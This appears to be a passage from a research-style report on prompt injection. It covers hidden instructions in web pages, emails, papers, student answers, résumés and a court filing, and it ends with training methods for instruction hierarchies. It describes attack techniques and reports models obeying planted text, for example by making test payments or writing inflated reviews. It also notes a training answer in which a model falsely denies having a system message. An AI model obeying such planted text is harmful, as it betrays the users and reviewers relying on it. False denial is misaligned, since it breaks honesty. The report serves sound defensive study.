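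Many of the remaining instructions were pranks, such as a request to change the tone of an answer. Some site owners wanted AI summaries to include more context, some wanted AI systems to recommend their business, and others tried to keep AI systems away. Google also found instructions for stealing data or deleting the user's files, but these were mostly crude, and many appeared to be experiments by individual site owners. Detections in the malicious category rose 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026.

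Google reports only a relative increase, which could mean a rise from 100 pages to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200, and two points in time are weak evidence of a trend. The search probably missed instructions in unusual wording, and the archive leaves out most social media. Google measured what people had written, not whether any AI system had followed it. Because Google sells both AI assistants and security services, it has reasons both to understate and to overstate the danger. Its finding that the attacks were unsophisticated is more credible because the security company Forcepoint, which published findings in the same week, did not find sophisticated coordinated campaigns either. Forcepoint did find the same templates on several sites, which it took as a sign of organised tools.

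Microsoft (2026) found a more commercial use of the method. Over 60 days, its researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and identified 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, designed to influence an assistant's memory. The links were typically behind buttons offering an AI summary of an article. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prefilled prompt to summarize the article and remember the company as a trusted source. All of the companies were real businesses, including some that gave health or financial advice and one that sold security products.

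This case falls between direct and indirect injection. The company writes the text, but the user's click submits it as the user's own message. Role tags offer little protection because they correctly mark the text as coming from the user's side of the conversation, and a model trained to rank instructions by source would give it the user's authority. Greshake and colleagues anticipated something similar in their category of user-driven injections, where an attacker gets people to enter the attacker's text themselves.

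Microsoft demonstrated the effect with a fictional website, which an assistant stored in its memory as a trusted source. It did not show that any of the 31 companies had changed a customer's decision, and its examples of serious harm, such as a finance chief who signs a large contract on a manipulated assistant's advice, are hypothetical. It acknowledged that the prompts worked better on some assistants than on others, and that it could no longer reproduce some earlier behaviour in its own Copilot. The post explains how to use email security software that Microsoft sells, but its count of prompts and companies is specific and doesn't depend on the hypothetical examples.

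The security company Zscaler tested what agents do with malicious pages it had found. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published in July 2026, describes a site that posed as documentation for a Python library. Its hidden text presented buying a three-dollar developer licence as the way to fix an error. Like the sixth quiz problem, the payment looked like part of the task the user had set.

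Zscaler built an agent that could browse and make payments, and tested it with 26 language models. The agent paid when it ran on four of them: Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, Llama 3.2 90B Vision Instruct, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. No real money was involved. The conditions favoured the attacker, because the agent had no spending limit and its instructions were to operate independently. Requiring a person to approve each payment could have prevented payment in all four cases. Four out of 26 is the share of models with which the agent paid, so it does not predict how often a given agent will pay. The test's mix of old and new models also differs from the mix people use.

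A second site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contained hidden claims that it was the official site. When Zscaler included the real site for comparison, none of the 26 models accepted the imitation. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the imitation when other web sources were present, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only source. Including the real site apparently helped a great deal, but two errors are too few to compare the models.

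Zscaler describes its results as showing "measurable real-world impact". The sites were real, but the payments took place only in its test. The cryptocurrency wallet on the first site had received money, but in larger amounts than the site asked for, and Zscaler suspects that the payments came from earlier attacks. The site also showed its payment options to human visitors, so even a matching payment would not have proved that an agent had made it. Infosecurity Magazine attributed the results to Zscaler's own sandbox. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in its monitor of AI incidents, lists financial losses among the results, but Zscaler's report contains no evidence of them.

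Attackers may also target a person and an AI system in the same message. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a campaign that Barracuda, an email security company, analysed in October. The email carried a malicious attachment for the recipient and hidden text that could get an assistant to summarise the message as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda did not report how widespread the campaign was.

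These reports are good evidence that people plant instructions for AI systems and that some of those people intend fraud. They are much weaker evidence of damage, since none identifies anyone who lost money because an agent followed planted text. However, a victim might not know why an assistant had recommended a product or a payment.

### A disclosed flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Researchers have tested such attacks on commercial products under controlled conditions and informed the developers. In August 2025 Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair demonstrated attacks on Google's Gemini through calendar invitations, emails and the titles of shared documents. According to Search Engine Journal, Gemini opened the windows and turned on the boiler in a real apartment after being asked to summarise the day's appointments. The researchers had informed Google in February, and before they published,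 Google added several protections, including a requirement that users confirm sensitive actions.

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using an employee's emails and files, so an email from a stranger could enter the same prompt as confidential documents. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes a flaw of the same name, through which a single crafted email could get Copilot to send business data to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft already restricted links and outside addresses and used a classifier to detect injections, but the attack got past all of these defenses.

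The security company Aim Labs found the flaw and reported it in January 2025. Microsoft finished the fix in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June. Microsoft fixed the service on its side, so customers did not have to install anything. Microsoft also said that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. EchoLeak therefore shows only that a deployed assistant could have leaked company data.

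Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, traces the danger to three things in one system: access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send data out. An assistant that lacks any one of these cannot leak data in this way, even if it follows the planted instruction. A useful office assistant tends to need the first two, because employees want it to read incoming mail, including mail from strangers, and to know what is in the company's files. Sending data out is therefore the easiest of the three to restrict. Reddy and Gujral recommend strict rules on which outside content an answer can load, as well as separating parts of the prompt by origin and limiting what the assistant can access.

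The flaw's official record, reproduced in the public vulnerability database GCVE, uses a category from conventional software security for programs that fail to neutralise "special elements" in output that another component will use. The category fits how the data got out reasonably well, since software can recognise a link or an image in Copilot's answer and refuse to load it, but it fits how the instructions got in as badly as the SQL remedies fit prompt injection. In 2026 Microsoft disclosed another flaw in the same product, which it also classed as command injection and had already fixed on its own servers too. That flaw could again have let an outsider obtain information.

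## Hidden text aimed at AI systems that judge documents

An attacker who plants text on a web page has to wait for an AI system to read it. Authors, students and job applicants have an advantage because the people who judge their work have to open the file. If a reviewer or employer passes that file to a language model, hidden text can influence the model's assessment. The attacker only wants praise or a higher score, so the model doesn't need access to email or payments for the attack to work.

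### Prompts for AI reviewers on arXiv

In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported that researchers had hidden instructions to AI systems in manuscripts on arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before publication. They hoped to influence peer review, in which a journal or conference asks other researchers to assess a manuscript. Some reviewers let a language model draft their assessment, so the hidden instructions could influence it. According to The Decoder, most of the papers came from computer science departments at 14 universities in eight countries.

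The psychologist Zhicheng Lin searched arXiv for typical phrases and found 18 manuscripts with hidden prompts, one more than Nikkei Asia found. In *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025), he sorted the prompts into four types.

| Type | Manuscripts | What the authors wanted from an AI reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Positive review | 10 | Only praise, in disregard of earlier instructions |
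| Acceptance | 3 | A recommendation to accept, for reasons the prompt supplied |
| Combined | 2 | Both of the above |
| Detailed outline | 3 | Four strengths to praise and four trivial weaknesses to mention |

The outline is the cleverest of these, because a few small criticisms make a review more believable. All three manuscripts with an outline used the same one, and seven of the ten simplest prompts were also identical. Lin takes this as a sign that authors copied the prompts from one another. He calls his count a lower bound, because an author could use a prompt in a confidential submission and remove it before posting the paper publicly. The same searches on four other preprint sites found nothing.

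A professor at KAIST, a South Korean university, called the practice unacceptable and announced the withdrawal of one paper. Waseda University in Japan defended it as a response to reviewers who use AI themselves. Under this defence, the prompt is a trap that catches only reviewers who use AI, which many publishers forbid.

Lin replies that a real trap would expose the reviewer without helping the author, for instance by telling the model to review a completely different paper. All 18 prompts favoured their authors. A request for praise also makes a poor trap, because a glowing report from a model looks much like one from a pleased human. This doesn't settle what any particular author intended. Lin classes the prompts as a questionable research practice, which is less serious than fabricating data and doesn't require proof of intent.

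### Measuring the effect on reviews

A favourable review of a paper with a hidden prompt is weak evidence that the prompt worked. When *Publish to Perish* (2025) tried one of the arXiv prompts in a simple test, the model rated the paper very highly both with and without the prompt, and it ignored the request to leave out negatives. Cursor's *Hidden AI prompt in academic papers proves effective* reports a test in which ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search service, praised one of the affected papers. Perplexity's answer repeated the prompt's list of merits, which is harder to attribute to a general habit of praise. Lin found that hidden prompts made no difference when he explicitly asked for criticism.

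*How to get your paper accepted by an AI reviewer* (Torrielli, Locci and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,600 trials on papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR. Torrielli (2025) describes the set-up in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Peer Review*. The researchers hid white text in 100 computer science papers and uploaded them to ChatGPT and Gemini through the ordinary web interfaces, as a reviewer would. They varied the text's goal, its position (beginning or end) and its form (a note that seemed to belong to the paper or a block of formatted directives).

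| Goal of the hidden text | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| An enthusiastic review | 92.9% | 85.6% |
| A harsh review | 52.8% | 79.0% |
| A refusal to write any review | 80.3% | 89.8% |
| A marker phrase in the review | 90.3% | 88.8% |

Across all five goals, the fifth of which was to send the reviewer to a website, ChatGPT followed the hidden text in 78 percent of trials and Gemini in 86 percent. Both models followed text at the beginning of a paper more often than text at the end, ChatGPT by 13.6 percentage points and Gemini by 10.

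The figures for enthusiastic reviews are the hardest to interpret. Torrielli compares the tone of the manipulated reviews with that of human reviews of the same papers, so he can't separate the effect of the hidden text from the model's own tendency to praise. His measure of tone also barely distinguishes human reviews of accepted papers (0.827) from those of rejected papers (0.816). The marker phrase is much better evidence because it contained Cyrillic letters that look like Latin ones, which a model is very unlikely to produce by chance.

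In Torrielli's own tests, ChatGPT inserted the marker in 90 percent of trials but wrote the harsh review in only 53 percent. This counts against his argument that anyone who can get a model to insert a marker can get it to do anything. A model may well follow an instruction to add something harmless more readily than one that changes its verdict.

In *Susceptibility of large language models to hidden nudge injection*, hidden text changed the recommendation in 608 of 720 simulated reviews of medical manuscripts. The rate was 57.2 percent for Claude, 82.8 for ChatGPT, 97.8 for Gemini and 100 for DeepSeek. When the researchers added a warning about hidden text to the prompt, the total fell only to 553. Claude's rate dropped to 38.9 percent, while ChatGPT's hardly changed.

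### Probes planted by conference organisers

A marker phrase gives the author no advantage, so it passes Lin's test for a real trap. Lin recommends that journals plant such text, and conferences have begun to do so. An *integrity probe* is hidden text that organisers add to a manuscript to expose AI-written reviews.

ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, had one rule that banned language models from reviewing and another that allowed them for limited purposes, such as polishing a review. The ban applied only to reviewers who had chosen it or said they would accept either rule. In *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, the organisers Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) explain how they enforced the ban. They compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases, drew two at random for each paper, and hid an instruction in the PDF to include both phrases in the review. A person then checked every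 match, partly to rule out reviewers who had noticed the hidden instruction and were only mentioning it.

The method comes from *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (2025), by Rao, Kumar, Lakkaraju and Shah. It relies on the random draw, because a reviewer who writes without AI doesn't know which phrases to avoid or include. Suppose such a review happens to contain ten phrases from the dictionary. The chance that both of the paper's phrases are among them is about

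$$\left(\frac{10}{170{,}000}\right)^2 \approx 3.5 \times 10^{-9}$$

or one in 290 million. A conference has many reviews, so the organisers also need to know the chance of at least one false match among all of them, which statisticians call the family-wise error rate. Agarwal and colleagues put it at 0.0001 for the reviews under the ban.

The probes exposed 795 reviews by 506 people. The organisers deleted these reviews. They also rejected 497 papers, about 2 percent of all submissions, because a reviewer designated for each paper had broken the ban. Their post originally linked the 497 papers to all 506 reviewers, but a correction on 26 March lowered the number of reviewers to 398 because the other 108 had no active submission tied to their reviewing.

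The 795 reviews were about 1 percent of all reviews, including those by people who were allowed to use AI, so the violation rate among reviewers under the ban must have been higher. The probes also missed anyone who reworded the model's output or removed the hidden text. In the organisers' tests, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80 percent of the time.

The practice has the advantage of enforcing a rule that reviewers had accepted, and it doesn't depend on software that guesses from style whether a text is AI-written. A match is good evidence that the reviewer used a model, though Agarwal and colleagues make no claim about the reviewer's intentions or the quality of the review. Shah, who was also ICML's scientific integrity chair, told The Transmitter that researchers had shown "overwhelming support" (*Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer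 reviews*, 2026). He is not neutral, since he is an author of the method.

The same article describes the objections people raised when NeurIPS planted probes later in 2026. The computer scientist Sören Auer said that setting a trap on the assumption of bad faith damages the trust that reviewing depends on. His objection carries less weight at ICML, where reviewers had agreed to the ban and the existence of the probes was public for almost the whole review period.

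In practice, reviewers may blame authors for a prompt that the conference planted. Auer sometimes converts papers to Word files, which makes some hidden text visible, and he at first rejected a NeurIPS paper because he thought its authors had planted the prompt, a natural conclusion after the arXiv affair. The NeurIPS committee says it tells reviewers who report a probe not to penalise the paper, but that doesn't help an author whose reviewer never reports it. At ICML, the penalty could also fall on co-authors who had done nothing wrong.

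Another reviewer, Sara Atito, found the same prompt in all four of her NeurIPS papers. If the phrases were also the same, the calculation behind ICML's error rate would not apply. Any reviewer might write one of the NeurIPS phrases, "The claims of the paper".

### Raising a grade

Teachers also use language models to mark work. They usually give the model the question, a rubric (marking scheme) and the student's answer. Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026), in *Important\*\* You should give me full credits!*, tested five models on 30 questions in artificial intelligence, essay writing, chemistry and earth science, with 100 real student answers to each question. They assumed the attacker was a student who submits once and has not seen the question or rubric in advance, so the added text had to work for any answer.

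Researchers tried three kinds of hidden text. The first was a handwritten command, such as one to replace the rubric. The second was a command that another model wrote and repeatedly revised, using only the resulting scores as feedback. The third was a set of 32 invented examples of graded answers, all given full marks regardless of quality. These examples steer the grader indirectly, by setting a pattern of generous marking rather than giving an order. Legitimate grading systems also use examples to show the model how strict to be.

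On average, the score rose in 56.9 percent of attempts. The invented examples were the most effective text overall and the only kind that often worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6. With Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, a handwritten command raised every score, by an average of 40 to 83 percent of the scale, depending on the set of questions.

Li and colleagues count any increase in score as a success, however small, so their success rate does not show how much scores rose. On one set of questions, the machine-revised command succeeded with GPT-5 mini in 28 percent of cases but raised the average score, which would matter more to a student, by only 1.4 percent of the scale.

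Li and colleagues then compared a warning in the grader's instructions with PIGuard, a separate model that screens answers for injections. The table shows how often the score still rose with each defence.

| Grader | Command, with warning | Command, with PIGuard | Examples, with warning | Examples, with PIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 54.0% | 6.3% | 72.8% | 14.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.3% | 22.2% | 56.3% | 23.0% |
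| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.3% | 0.8% | 40.1% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.2% | 4.1% | 84.4% | 16.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.9% | 7.0% | 72.7% | 18.2% |

Warnings lowered the rates for both kinds of text on average and changed honest students' grades by less than 1 percent, but most graders remained easy to manipulate. The figures for PIGuard somewhat overstate its effectiveness because they are based on the assumption that the system can restore every answer it flags to the score it would have received without the added text.

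A small case study measured attention weights in one model, Qwen3-4B, averaged over all layers and heads. Each sentence of the rubric normally received a weight between 0.005 and 0.015. When the researchers added a handwritten command, it received more weight than the rubric. The rubric's weight fell by about 0.001, and the weight of other parts of the prompt fell by about 0.0002. Some decrease was inevitable because the weights always add up to 1.

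Li and colleagues compared three warnings. One, placed before the student's answer, told the model to treat the answer as data and cut the weight on the injected command by 54.5 percent. The other two, placed after the answer, cut it by about 28 and 32 percent, even though one of them received more weight than the early warning did. Tokens draw only on earlier ones, so only a warning placed before the command can affect how the model processes it. Li and colleagues credit the early warning's position too, along with the explicit boundary it sets between instructions and data. But the warnings differed in both wording and position, and one model's average weights cannot show which difference mattered for the grade.

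Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) reported a more reassuring result in *This is an Excellent Paper*. In about 40,000 trials, models graded 72 student papers and 72 longer research papers, some containing an injected demand for full marks. The demand raised scores by an average of 2.6 percentage points across Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro was the exception, adding more than 10 points when a long demand appeared at the beginning or middle of a research paper. The older and smaller GPT-4o mini added almost 20 points on average.

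The two studies' findings conflict less than they first appear to. Li and colleagues mostly tested smaller models, and Wanjura and colleagues did not try invented examples, the most effective text in Li's study. Claude resisted plain commands in both studies. Wanjura and colleagues also found that the most capable models were the hardest to sway, which weakens Torrielli's claim that better instruction-following makes a model easier to manipulate. The beginning of a document is not always the best place for an attacker's text, since GPT-4o mini was most susceptible to text at the end.

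Even when a model resists, the teacher may never learn of the attempt, because the frontier models mentioned the injection in only 1.4 percent of trials.

### Hidden keywords in résumés

These experiments show what hidden text can do, but not how many people use it. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, examined 196,682 résumés from hireEZ, a company whose software matches applicants to jobs. Their program looked for text that a person could not see, and a language model then judged whether it was an attempt at manipulation or a formatting accident. The program flagged 2,030 résumés, about 1 percent.

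Zhang and colleagues call this a conservative lower bound, but their checks don't quite support that. They estimate that 86.1 percent of the flags were correct, which leaves about 1,750 résumés, or 0.9 percent. To look for missed cases, they inspected 100 résumés that neither this program nor a second detector had flagged, and found no hidden text. A sample that small could easily miss a rate of 1 or 2 percent.

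More than 90 percent of the flagged résumés contained no instruction. In these, applicants had hidden lists of skills or invented experience, probably to match the keywords in a job advertisement. Zhang and colleagues count this as prompt injection, and *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also uses a broad definition that covers self-promotional text. But hidden keywords are more like the white text once aimed at search engines than prompt injection. The study's proportions imply that only about 140 résumés, or roughly one in 1,400, contained a command. Duke University's *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* is therefore misleading when it refers to "hidden instructions" in at least 1 percent of résumés.

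In the data that go back to 2019, the flagged share stayed between 0.6 and 0.8 percent until 2023, rose to about 1.2 percent in 2024, and fell to 0.67 percent in the second half of 2025. The same page nevertheless describes the trend as accelerating. The estimated number of flagged résumés on hireEZ's matching service did keep growing, but only because the service received more résumés. Applicants in the early cases must have been aiming at ordinary keyword searches, because language models were not yet widely used for screening.

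Hidden keywords are hard to detect from the text alone, because a concealed list of skills reads like a visible one. On a test set in which 1 percent of résumés had hidden text, two general injection detectors found 7 percent and 5 percent of the cases. A third found 87 percent, but less than 1 percent of its alarms were correct. Comparing the extracted text with the visible page works better, even when the hidden text contains no instructions.

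### A motion in a Connecticut court

On 24 July 2026, a man representing himself in a Connecticut lawsuit, *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*, filed a motion containing tiny white text. According to the judge, quoted in Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings*, the text directed any AI model to agree with the filing and work towards reversing an earlier decision against him. 404 Media downloaded the filings from the court's website and found the hidden text in them. Its article *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* also reports that he hid more messages in later filings, including a link to a cartoon scene.

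The text could not have influenced the court. A person working there noticed it, and the judge, Walter Spader Jr., stated that the court does not use AI to process documents. He still punished the attempt by revoking the plaintiff's right to file electronically, according to *Hidden in Plain Sight* by the law firm Holland & Hart. Thomson Reuters' *When a filing says one thing to the judge* reports that he compared the hidden text to an improper *ex parte* communication, in which one side contacts the court without the other's knowledge. Holland & Hart advises litigators to check filings and documents received from opponents for invisible text, since lawyers may use AI tools even where the judge does not.

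## Training models to rank instructions by source

In the grading experiments, most models were still easy to manipulate even when the grader's instructions included a warning. A model's developer can go further and train it to treat an instruction according to who sent it, as marked by the role tag.

### The proposal of 2024

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) traced prompt injection, prompt leaking and related attacks to a common cause, which was that models often gave a sentence from a stranger's web page the same priority as one from the developer. They compared this to a computer on which every program runs with full control of the machine. Operating systems deal with that problem by giving programs different levels of privilege, and they proposed similar levels for prompts. System messages rank highest, followed by user messages, the model's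 own earlier output, and the results of tools such as web search. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one from the higher-ranked source.

A model should still follow a lower-ranked instruction that doesn't conflict with anything above it. Suppose a developer sets up a chatbot to sell cars. A customer who asks for the best family car, or for replies in Spanish, gives what Wallace and colleagues call an *aligned* instruction. An order to sell a car for one dollar is *misaligned*, and so is a request to explain a physics equation, even though the developer never prohibited physics. The model therefore has to infer what the developer would want, which is debatable in some cases. It should ignore a misaligned instruction and carry on with its task, or refuse if it can't proceed.

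To make training examples of aligned instructions, the researchers had a language model write compound requests, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, and split them into parts. They put the parts at different levels of the hierarchy and trained the model to respond as if the whole request had come from the system message. For misaligned instructions, they trained the model to respond as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction.

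For translation and summarising, Wallace and colleagues were stricter and counted every instruction in the user's text as misaligned. They first told the model, in a temporary system message, to treat such instructions as data, and discarded the answers in which the injection still worked. They then trained the model on the remaining answers without that message, so that it would behave as if the message were always there. For web pages, they trained a second model to write injections that confused the first, and used the answer to the original page, without the injection, as the training target.

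The examples on prompt leaking teach the model to refuse requests for the system message but to answer simple questions about it, such as whether the chatbot has a browser. One target answer is troubling because it denies that the system message exists, which confidentiality doesn't require. When a user asks what the first message of the chat says, the model learns to reply that it is the user's own question, which is false whenever a system message comes before it.

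Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples and compared it with a version that had received similar training without them. Resistance to attack improved on all the main tests, by up to 63 percent. It also improved by up to 34 percent on kinds of attack left out of the training, including injections through tools other than the browser. Describing the ranking in the system message without this training worked much less well. However, the model trained on the examples more often refused harmless requests that looked like attacks and harmless questions about its system message. The researchers expected that powerful attacks would still succeed.

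### How OpenAI and Anthropic state the priorities

OpenAI describes how its models should behave in its public Model Spec. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) summarises the ranking in the Spec, from highest to lowest, as system, developer, user, tool. OpenAI has split the old system role, so system messages now come from OpenAI itself and developer messages come from the company that builds a product on the model. What most people call a product's system prompt therefore often ranks second. In OpenAI's example, a developer sets up a maths tutor that must not give away answers, and a student asks for the solution of x² + 2x + 1 = 0. The model should help the student factor the equation and leave the last step to them.

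The Model Spec gives tool results, attached files and quoted text no authority by default, so the model should treat any instructions in them as information. Someone with authority can delegate some of it to these sources, for instance when a user asks the model to follow the steps in a manual.

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026 to describe how its Claude models should think and behave, assigns trust to people and organisations instead of message types. Claude should generally give most trust to Anthropic, then to operators (the businesses that build on Claude), then to users, but the constitution says this is not a strict ranking. Operators may restrict what Claude does for users, but they may not turn it against users' basic interests, and Claude should always be willing to tell users what it can't help with so they can look elsewhere. Documents, search results and tool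 outputs are not part of the ranking. If a user shares an email containing instructions, Claude should take into account that the email contains them but not treat them as commands.

### IH-Challenge

Wallace's method depended on examples that a model could fail for the wrong reasons. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer OpenAI training set meant to avoid this. A model may break a high-ranked rule because the rule is too complicated, not because it has followed the wrong source. If another language model grades the answers, its mistakes can reward the wrong behaviour. Careless training can also produce a model that resists attackers only by refusing every request, which makes it useless.

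Guo and colleagues first define the hierarchy mathematically. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the responses that the source at rank i would accept. The model works down the ranks:

$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if } B_{i-1} \cap C_i \neq \varnothing \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the system message requires JSON, a data format. B₁ is then the set of all JSON responses. If the developer wants the word "kiwi" in every response, B₂ is the set of JSON responses that contain that word. If the user then asks for plain prose with no JSON, no response in B₂ satisfies the request, so B₃ is the same as B₂ and the model ignores the request.

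Read literally, the formula has two odd consequences. If the user asks for plain prose and a short answer, both requests are discarded, although the model could easily have kept the answer short. The model should also follow a stranger's instruction on a web page, such as a request to praise a particular shop, as long as it is compatible with every higher-ranked instruction. Under the Model Spec's default, that instruction has no authority.

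The training tasks are deliberately simple. Each has a high-ranked rule, an empty slot for a lower-ranked message and a short Python program that checks the response.

| Kind of task | Example |
|---|---|
| One rule | Include a certain word, or never reveal a PIN |
| Several rules | Two to six such rules at once |
| Reading a message | Find the latest city name and print it in an exact format |
| Harmless requests that look forbidden | Give a password that the instructions describe as not confidential |

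In the last kind of task, a refusal counts as a failure, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse whenever it sees the word "password". A language model drafted the tasks. The researchers kept those whose grading programs could distinguish right sample answers from wrong ones, and reviewed them by hand. Each program checks only the high-ranked rule, so it works whatever the attacker puts in the slot.

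The attacker is another language model without safety restrictions. It is given the rule and writes a message meant to get the model to break it. It can test drafts on the current version of the model and revise them, up to a fixed number of attempts. Its final message goes into the slot, and the model in training writes several responses. The Python program scores them, and reinforcement learning makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. The attacker isn't trained, but it has to find harder messages as the model improves. Guo and colleagues also mixed in other tasks, such as writing and tool use, to preserve the model's general abilities.

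They trained one model, GPT-5-Mini, and called the result GPT-5-Mini-R.

| Test | GPT-5-Mini | GPT-5-Mini-R |
|---|---|---|
| Average over 16 tests of the hierarchy | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Attacks by people who adapted to the model, resisted | 63.8% | 88.2% |
| Conflicts between developer and user, resolved correctly | 83% | 95% |
| Conflicts between system and developer, resolved correctly | 86% | 86% |
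| Unsafe behaviour with a safety policy in the system prompt | 6.6% | 0.7% |
| Harmless tasks like those in the training set, completed | 79% | 100% |
| Harmless tasks from Tensor Trust, an online game, completed | 91% | 90% |
| Chat answers preferred to those of the older model o1 | 71% | 66% |
| Score for user preference | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The result against human attackers is the most impressive, because people can try ideas that the training attacker never used. Their success rate fell by two thirds, though about one attack in eight still worked. Guo and colleagues also report that the model nearly always passed an internal test of injections against agents, but this result gives less assurance because the test used a fixed list of attacks.

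The training doesn't seem to have made the model refuse more in general. Its perfect score on harmless tasks is limited evidence of this, because the training included very similar tasks, but its score also hardly changed on the Tensor Trust tasks, which came from elsewhere. Scores in science and mathematics held up too. However, the last two rows of the table, which OpenAI puts under the heading "No capability regressions", show the model losing five points in one comparison of its chat answers and six in the other. A developer might accept that loss for better security, but users liked the answers somewhat less. It is also unclear why the model got no better at handling conflicts between system and developer instructions.

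### SecAlign's preference training

Many applications only need the model to distinguish the user's instruction from the data it applies to. Chen and colleagues had already trained models to do this in StruQ (2024), and Wallace and colleagues contrast that method with their own. StruQ puts the instruction and the data in separate fields and trains the model to ignore any instruction in the data field. SecAlign, a later method by some of the same researchers, keeps the two fields but trains the model on pairs of answers.

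Each pair starts with an ordinary training example, such as a request to translate a text. The researchers insert an unrelated instruction into the text and prepare two answers, one that carries out the user's request and one that carries out the inserted instruction. The first is always the preferred answer, so nobody has to judge which is better. In the geography worksheet, the preferred answer would translate the sentence about rivers into German, and the rejected answer would name the rivers.

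SecAlign then uses direct preference optimisation, a standard method for training a model to prefer one answer to another. It minimises this loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here x is the prompt with the inserted instruction, y_w the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the loss responds to the difference between the two logarithms. The model being trained gives the probability p_θ, and a copy saved before this training gives p_ref. At the start the two probabilities are equal, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. The loss falls as the model gives the preferred answer a higher probability than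 the copy does, and the rejected answer a lower one. Ordinary fine-tuning on good answers has no term for the rejected answer, so it doesn't directly train the model not to obey the injection.

The model should ignore every instruction in the data, so it never has to determine whether one is compatible with the user's wishes. This works well for translation and summarising, but less well for an assistant that handles incoming mail, where the user wants some of the requests carried out.

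*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends preference training to five levels, and notes that no published method had trained a hierarchy of more than three or four. It makes the loss depend on how serious a violation is, on the view that overriding a platform's safety rules is worse than overriding a user's preference. Other researchers have changed the model's architecture as well as its training data. According to *Seeing Through Conflicts* (2026), Wu and colleagues (2024) gave each level its own embedding, a list of numbers that becomes part of the model's representation of a token. The model therefore gets the rank with every token, not just from a single tag at the start of the message. *Seeing Through Conflicts* extends the training to instructions in images, which earlier work on the hierarchy had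 left out.

### Conflicts without an attacker

A model that follows the hierarchy should be able to resolve a conflict when nobody is trying to trick it. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this with contradictory rules about form. For example, the system message might require at least ten sentences while the user asks for fewer than five. They combined 100 writing tasks with six kinds of conflict, each in both directions, to make 1,200 prompts. They also tested longer, more natural versions of these prompts.

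When given a single rule, the six models, which included GPT-4o and a Claude model of the time, followed it in 75 to 91 percent of cases. When the rules conflicted, they followed only the system message's rule in 9.6 to 45.8 percent of cases on average, depending on the model. Results improved when the system message emphasised that the model must always follow its rule, but the best was 63.8 percent, for GPT-4o on the shorter prompts. The models seldom mentioned the contradiction.

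Geng and colleagues also counted a response as a failure if it satisfied neither rule, for example by answering in both English and French when each rule demanded one language. The failures in these figures are therefore not all cases where the model followed the user. GPT-4o mentioned the conflict in 12 percent of its responses. Of those, 48 percent followed the system message, under 1 percent followed the user, and the rest satisfied neither. When the smaller of the two Llama models mentioned the conflict, it followed the user about half the time, so the ranking did fail for that model. The models tested are from 2024 or earlier, and later ones do much better on conflicts between system and user.

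Real agents may have more than four sources of instructions. A programming agent can receive rules from the company, the project, a settings file and the user, and several of these may arrive under the same role tag. In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave every instruction a visible number for its rank and told the model to follow the lower-numbered instruction when two conflict. The test has 853 tasks with up to 12 ranks. In the programming tasks, the model has to solve a problem while working out which rules on indentation, names and quotation marks apply.

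The best of the ten models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 42.7 percent of the tasks, and GPT-5.4 passed 39.5 percent. Performance fell with more ranks and conflicts, even when the number of rules the model finally had to satisfy stayed the same. It dropped by 6.8 to 24.1 percentage points from the easiest version to the hardest.

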